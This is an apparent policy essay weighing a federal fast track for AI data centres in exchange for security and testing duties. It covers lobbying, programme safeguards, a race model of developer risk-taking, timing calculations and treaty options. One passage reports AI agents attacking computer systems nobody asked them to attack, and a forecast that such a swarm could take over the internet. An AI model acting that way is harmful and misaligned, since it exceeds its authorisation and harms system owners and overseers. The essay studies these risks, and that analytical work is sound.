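If an AI fast track attracts only developers that were already secure, the public gets very little in return for the construction time those companies save. Attracting companies that already behave well can be useful when it saves inspectors' time. For example, customs officers who know that one importer is reliable can search another's containers instead. But a developer with excellent security still needs inspections, because a theft could do so much harm.

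An AI agency could measure changes in every applicant's security by staging the same kind of attack on the company's systems when it applies and again a year later. There are too few frontier developers for a good statistical comparison, but the agency would at least know whether each one had become harder to steal from.

### Federal sites and lobbying in 2026

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum leads the White House's push for AI infrastructure and oversees most federal land. In *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands*, a ProPublica investigation, Olalde (2026) reports that Burgum has spent significant time meeting some of the biggest AI companies. He also has investments worth between $18.1 million and $64.4 million in AI companies, through an investment firm he co-founded. The range is wide because officials don't have to disclose exact values.

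The meetings alone aren't evidence of favouritism, since Trump's order on data centres told the department to consult industry. Save Our Parks, a group that campaigns for public land, based its estimate of Burgum's investments on the companies' marketing materials. Many firms now advertise themselves as AI companies, so the true figure could be lower. But an official with broad investments in AI stands to gain from the industry's growth, whichever developer wins a particular site. So the investments are more reason to worry that Burgum would be reluctant to find fault with data centres in general than that he would favour one applicant.

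The government has plenty of land to offer. According to a federal report cited by Olalde, 91.3 million acres of public land are suitable for data centres, an area nearly the size of Montana. Officials' time is much scarcer, so the order in which they process applications could matter more than who gets the best site.

The first approval on public land went to Townsite Solar 2, the developer of a solar farm in Nevada, rather than to one of the largest AI companies. Groetzinger recounts that the Bureau of Land Management approved the company's 80-acre data centre without a public comment period or a new environmental review, after Boulder City voted against hosting the project on city land. Rivals had no chance to bid because the bureau amended a right that the company already held. That approval is frozen, so it is too early to say which companies will benefit. The bureau has received at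 least 16 more applications and is reportedly considering a 3,700-acre campus near Twin Falls, Idaho.

Companies are also lobbying the states. In September 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone, its data centre company QTS, the Japanese investor SoftBank and several construction unions formed the American Infrastructure Alliance. At its launch, the American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) called itself the first nationwide coalition of labour and business of its kind. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance wants to help state and local officials write data centre standards in 2027 and hopes they will drop plans for moratoriums in return. The alliance's first campaigns are in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina.

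This is where large firms are most likely to write rules that suit themselves. A rule that every new data centre must bring its own power plant, for example, would please worried residents and shut out most small builders. The unions want construction jobs, so they have little reason to object. But no one can write workable rules without advice from people who build data centres, and the alliance is fairly open about what it wants. It would be a sign of self-serving rules if the states adopted the alliance's wording and no one outside the alliance could comply. The promises the alliance has tested in polls are about electricity prices, jobs and tax revenue, and keeping them would not make a model safer.

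The industry has money but little support. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that a group backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president says it has $50 million to campaign for data centres. But the group's own poll in Ohio found that 67% of people viewed data centres unfavourably and 18% favourably. In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, until recently a keen supporter, halted approvals for new data centres. If that halt lasts, a place in a federal fast lane will be more valuable.

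Lobbyists have done better in Congress. Data centre companies, the Institute for Progress and many other groups signed a letter asking for faster permits. Johnson (2026), who opposed the December permitting act, argues in *Permitting the AI Bubble* that it gave the signatories all three of their main demands. The signatories also included renewable energy groups and manufacturers, who wanted faster permits for their own reasons. As part of the same deal, Congress made data centres pay for their electricity and grid upgrades.

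### Keeping the lane open

The best-supported safeguard is an inspector who doesn't work for the agency running the programme. Outside auditors exposed most of the failures in the three older programmes. But exposure wasn't enough to fix OSHA's programme. GAO criticised it in 2009, and four years later the Labor Department's inspector general found that it still included members with serious violations. An inspector for an AI fast track would need the power to suspend a company's benefits as well as to publish reports. CAISI could test the models, but it may be too close to the programme to act as its inspector. It is part of the Commerce Department, which Trump's order tells other departments to consult about which companies should get federal sites.

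Published criteria help if they cover removing members as well as admitting them. All three programmes had written entry tests and still kept members that no longer deserved membership. GAO blamed some of CBP's inconsistency on its lack of clear, documented rules for when to suspend a company. An AI agency could state in advance that it will suspend a developer's next permit if the developer has a model stolen or refuses a test, and require officials to publish their reasons for any exception. Such rules would have forced officials to explain why they reinstated the air carrier, though nobody has shown that the rules would have stopped it.

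Past programmes also offer some support for an end date. Performance Track members had to reapply every three years, and the EPA turned 16 away. Top members of OSHA's programme keep their status indefinitely unless the agency acts, and in 2013 it was late in re-evaluating 200 of them. If status lapses automatically, a late review hurts the company, which gives it a reason to cooperate. Automatic expiry works poorly for a data centre that has already opened early, but Congress could close the whole fast track to new applicants after, say, five years unless it voted to continue.

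The older programmes offer little evidence about open competition, because they admitted any applicant that met the criteria. When sites are limited, competition is still the simplest way to expose favouritism, since losing bidders will compare their scores with the winner's. But scoring bidders on financial strength or experience favours companies that are already ahead. An agency could set a minimum for both and then choose the bidder that offers the strongest security and testing commitments.

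Reserving places for smaller firms has the least evidence behind it, although Biden's order tried a version of it. Sites with fewer than 100 workers rose from 28% to 39% of OSHA's programme between 2003 and 2008, which shows that small workplaces can meet a demanding standard. But small workplaces can belong to huge organisations, and many of the new members were probably post offices. A gigawatt AI site would be far too big for most startups, but reserving 5% of its power would set aside 50 megawatts that several small developers could share. They would need the same protection against theft as the main tenant, so the agency should help them pay for security rather than exempt them from it.

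## Whether the bargain would slow or speed a dangerous race

Every developer that accepts the bargain gets more computing power sooner. If a developer uses that power to build dangerous models earlier, the faster access that the government traded for safety commitments will have made AI less safe.

This objection can apply even if the duties are useful. It depends on three assumptions: that the fast track makes the total supply of computing power grow sooner, that dangerous abilities arrive earlier as a result, and that researchers and legislators would have made good use of the lost time. If all three are true, the harm from the lost time might exceed the benefit of the duties.

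Supporters of the bargain can reply that companies will build the data centres anyway, so the public may as well get something in return. Secure sites would also make it harder for rivals to steal models, and a developer with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to proceed more cautiously.

The claim that the data centres are coming anyway is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case for the bargain. The offer is valuable to developers only if it lets them open sites earlier, so a fast track that saves no time adds no danger but also gives them no reason to accept duties.

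Both claims can be true if a shortage of chips limits the industry's total computing capacity. In that case, a company that opens a site early gets chips that would have gone to a rival's building in Texas, so it gains a great deal while the industry as a whole hardly speeds up. But the Institute for Progress considers reliable power the greatest bottleneck for the largest sites. If that is right, supplying power earlier increases total capacity.

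### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can make developers careless. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

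A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 10, dropping every precaution rarely changes who wins, but when μ is 0.1 it usually does.

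Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But its AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The team keeps cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

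se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en.

How much risk a team takes depends on what it knows about the other teams' skill. A team that knows only its own skill, x, chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the least skilled teams take the most risk. If every team knows every other team's skill, the most skilled team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second. A leader that is ahead by Δ can choose s = Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to take more risk to overtake it. The table gives the chance of disaster for some invented values.

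| Race | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, less enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, skill matters more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams and more weight on skill always make the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, though not always when each team knows only its own skill. Surprisingly, ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to take risks. Frontier developers can try one another's models and compare test scores, so their situation is probably closest to the last column.

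### Adding a fast track to the model

Armstrong and colleagues didn't include a fast track, but one is easy to add. The two teams in the first row know nothing about skill, so they choose a safety level of 0.5. Suppose the government offers to add 0.3 to the score of any team whose safety level is at least 0.8. The bonus exactly offsets the extra caution, so both teams accept, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 20%.

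If the government asks only for guards and locks, both teams take the bonus and leave their safety levels at 0.5. The chance of disaster stays at 50%, and the AI arrives sooner.

The offer could also attract new competitors. With five teams, each would choose a safety level of only 0.2, so the bonus would have to be twice as large to make 0.8 worthwhile. Reserving space for small developers is good for competition, but in this model it is dangerous unless they must meet the same safety standard as everyone else.

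A fast track can do harm by helping the second-placed team most, which happens whenever the leader has less use for the government's offer. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.4, so at full enmity it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the leader already has all the electricity it needs and the fast track lets its rival close the gap to 0.1, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1.

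A rival can also erase the lead by stealing the leader's AI system, and the race model predicts that the leader will then take no precautions. Security duties can therefore make the race safer even if they don't cover how an AI system behaves, provided that they protect a real lead.

The effect of information on the race creates a problem for government testing. If CAISI published a detailed comparison of developers' unreleased models, each developer could see how close its rivals were. It would be safer to publish whether each developer had kept its promises, but not how capable its models were. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, however, that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach agreements.

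The model is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size. It assumes a single prize and a single possible disaster, whereas real developers release many AI systems and can learn from accidents. It also does not include time, so it leaves out the harm done by an earlier arrival.

### When the duties outweigh the lost time

Suppose that without the bargain, the first very dangerous model would appear in 2031 and have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With the bargain, the safety commitments cut that chance to 8%, but the model appears in 2030.

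If the extra year would have made no difference, the risk falls from 10% to 8%. But suppose a year of safety research and better laws would have cut the risk by 30%. Without that year the model's risk is 14.3%, and the duties reduce it only to 11.4%, so the bargain has made things worse. The two effects cancel out if a year of preparation would have cut the risk by exactly a fifth. If d is the share of the risk that a year of preparation removes, total risk falls only if:

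0.8/(1 − d) < 1, so d < 0.2

The result changes if the fast track saves less time, or if only some developers accept the duties.

| The duties cut total risk by | The dangerous model arrives earlier by | The bargain helps if a year of preparation would cut the risk by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | One year | 20% |
| 10% | One year | 10% |
| 20% | Three months | 59% |
| 10% | Three months | 34% |
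| 5% | Three months | 19% |

For a single site, three months is a more realistic estimate than a year of how much sooner a fast track could bring dangerous models. If a developer has five gigawatts and doubles its computing power every year, one extra gigawatt gives it a fifth more computing power, which is about three months of its normal growth. A fast track for dozens of sites could bring dangerous models much sooner than that.

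The calculation has to include every dangerous model, not just the first. Suppose that without the bargain, developers would release two dangerous models a year from the start of 2031 until someone found a reliable way to make them safe at the end of 2034. Eight models with a 1% risk each carry a combined risk of about 7.7%. If the bargain made the releases start a year earlier but cut the risk of each model to 0.8%, there would be ten models and the combined risk would still be about 7.7%. If the dangerous period were shorter, the same bargain would increase the combined risk, because the extra year would add proportionally more models.

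Experts disagree about how much an extra year would reduce the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making models pursue the aims people intend) could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". If a year halved the risk, losing that year would raise the risk by far more than a 20% cut could offset, but losing three months would not.

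Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. If each year removed a fifth of the remaining risk, removing nine-tenths of it would take about ten years, and a bargain that took away one of those years would only break even.

### Computing power and the pace of research

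China's shortage of chips is some of the best evidence that computing power limits progress. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A Tencent executive made a similar complaint in 2025.

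Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind American ones and lists computing power as a constraint, but says a lack of capital causes some of the shortage. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient for frontier models, though it benefits when Chinese competitors can't get chips.

Computing power may matter more now that AI does much of the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an estimate METR published in November 2026. METR found that Anthropic's scores on a version of a common index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

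At that pace, bringing a model forward by six months reduces the world's preparation by about as much as bringing it forward by a year would have before, if preparation means keeping up with what models can do. The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

It is also unclear how the acceleration changes the value of a new data centre. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a developer with more chips can run more research at once. But if those systems find more efficient training methods, the developer may need fewer chips for the same result, and a delay in building a data centre would then slow it down less than before.

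In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared in September that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet in six to 12 months. If his forecast is right, speeding up AI development by even a few months might matter.

### What security protects

The value of stopping theft depends on the size of the lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

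If a developer has a nine-month lead that theft would wipe out, and the chance of theft is 50%, the lead is worth four and a half months on average. Security that cuts the chance to 20% raises the average to just over seven months. The gain of nearly three months could justify bringing the model forward by a few weeks, but only if the developer uses some of its protected lead to be careful.

The known thefts of AI research from frontier developers don't show how often rivals steal finished models. Tighter building security also wouldn't stop rivals from training on a model's answers, which they can collect as ordinary customers. Smuggled chips help rivals build their own models, and CNAS (2025) reports that illegal access to advanced chips has helped China narrow the American lead.

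### Whether a leader slows down

The argument that a lead gives time for caution depends on leaders using that time. In June 2026 Anthropic said it wanted the world to have the option of slowing down but did not call for an immediate pause of its own. It argued that one developer stopping would only change who was in the lead, according to Quartz (2026).

By September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles.

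In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first large stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that pretraining would not begin until at least January.

The delay probably did little to slow dangerous abilities, because Anthropic's other research continued. In Lifland's forecasting model, the delay pushed them back by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic also agreed to try a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout the coming acceleration.

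Anthropic delayed the training without getting a faster permit in return. That gives some support to the argument about leads, but a government that offered speed in exchange for the same security work might have gained little beyond what Anthropic was already doing. Less cautious developers would be better targets for the offer.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that a leading developer can pull others towards better safety practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this acceleration outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic's attempt to lead makes others race too and even its best safety practices are nowhere near good enough. A fast track would also speed up the race if it helped the safest company move faster and its competitors responded by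 building more.

### Rivals abroad

A conditional fast track is unlikely to push much work abroad, since a company can decline it and still build in Texas. It also shouldn't help China catch up if developers that accept the safety commitments still save time overall.

Duties that recur with every release are more of a problem. A three-month delay to each American model would use up between a quarter and half of a lead of six to 12 months. *America First*, a Substack essay, suggests that the United States could slow down alone without falling behind because only it can produce frontier models. Lifland thinks this would not be enough, because the world needs many years of extra safety work and the lead is much shorter than that.

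Governments have shown little interest in slowing down together. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown an American strategy of containment, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29* that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks told developers to slow down if they wanted to, without waiting for permission.

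The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. He has also ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

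### A conditional AI safety treaty

Countries could avoid falling behind one another by accepting the same duties together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and leaves the exact threshold to government AI safety institutes. Earlier proposals for international agreements set the threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations, well below the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53.

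The treaty would work as follows:

1. Cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much computing power they use, which helps officials find models above the threshold.
2. Public institutes test each of these models while it is still in development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and management.
3. If an institute finds that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the country where the developer is based must make sure that development pauses.
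4. Countries check on one another by tracking chip sales, looking for data centres from a distance and inspecting sites.

The treaty is conditional because development continues unless the tests find too much danger. It would cover both military and civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would work only if the United States and China both took part.

These duties resemble the ones an American agency might put in a lease, apart from the power to order a pause. That power would be hard to use fairly, because Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests can't certify that a model is safe. China might suspect that an American institute had commercial motives for judging a Chinese model too dangerous, and the United States might suspect the same of a Chinese institute judging an American model.

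Scholefield and colleagues think trade and a share of AI's benefits are the most promising ways to persuade countries to join. They describe an earlier proposal under which members would restrict trade in AI products with countries that don't enforce common standards. This would work like a conditional fast track between countries, with market access as the reward instead of permits. Access to American chips could serve the same purpose, but China has learned to expect export controls whatever it does, so Washington would need to make a credible promise to relax them.

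In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) considers major safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident. If that is right, an American fast track may first be used to develop tests and security standards that a treaty could adopt later.

### Limiting computing power instead

Some people who want a slower race would rather restrict the reward the bargain offers. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

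Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. It argues that even this crude limit would cause a significant delay, because AI that improves itself needs enormous amounts of new capacity. A limit on buildings is also easier to check than a promise about models, since satellites can detect construction and heat.

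Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Unlike limits on dangerous models, limits on computing power also hold back harmless uses such as medical research. But capping computing power doesn't depend on tests that inspectors can't yet trust, which is a considerable advantage if dangerous abilities are only a year or two away.

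Lifland would limit only the computing power that companies use for AI research. An agency offering a fast track could try something similar by leasing a site for serving customers and forbidding research there. A developer could easily get around that condition by moving its customers to the new site and training its next model on the chips that used to serve them. The limit would therefore have to apply to all of the company's data centres.
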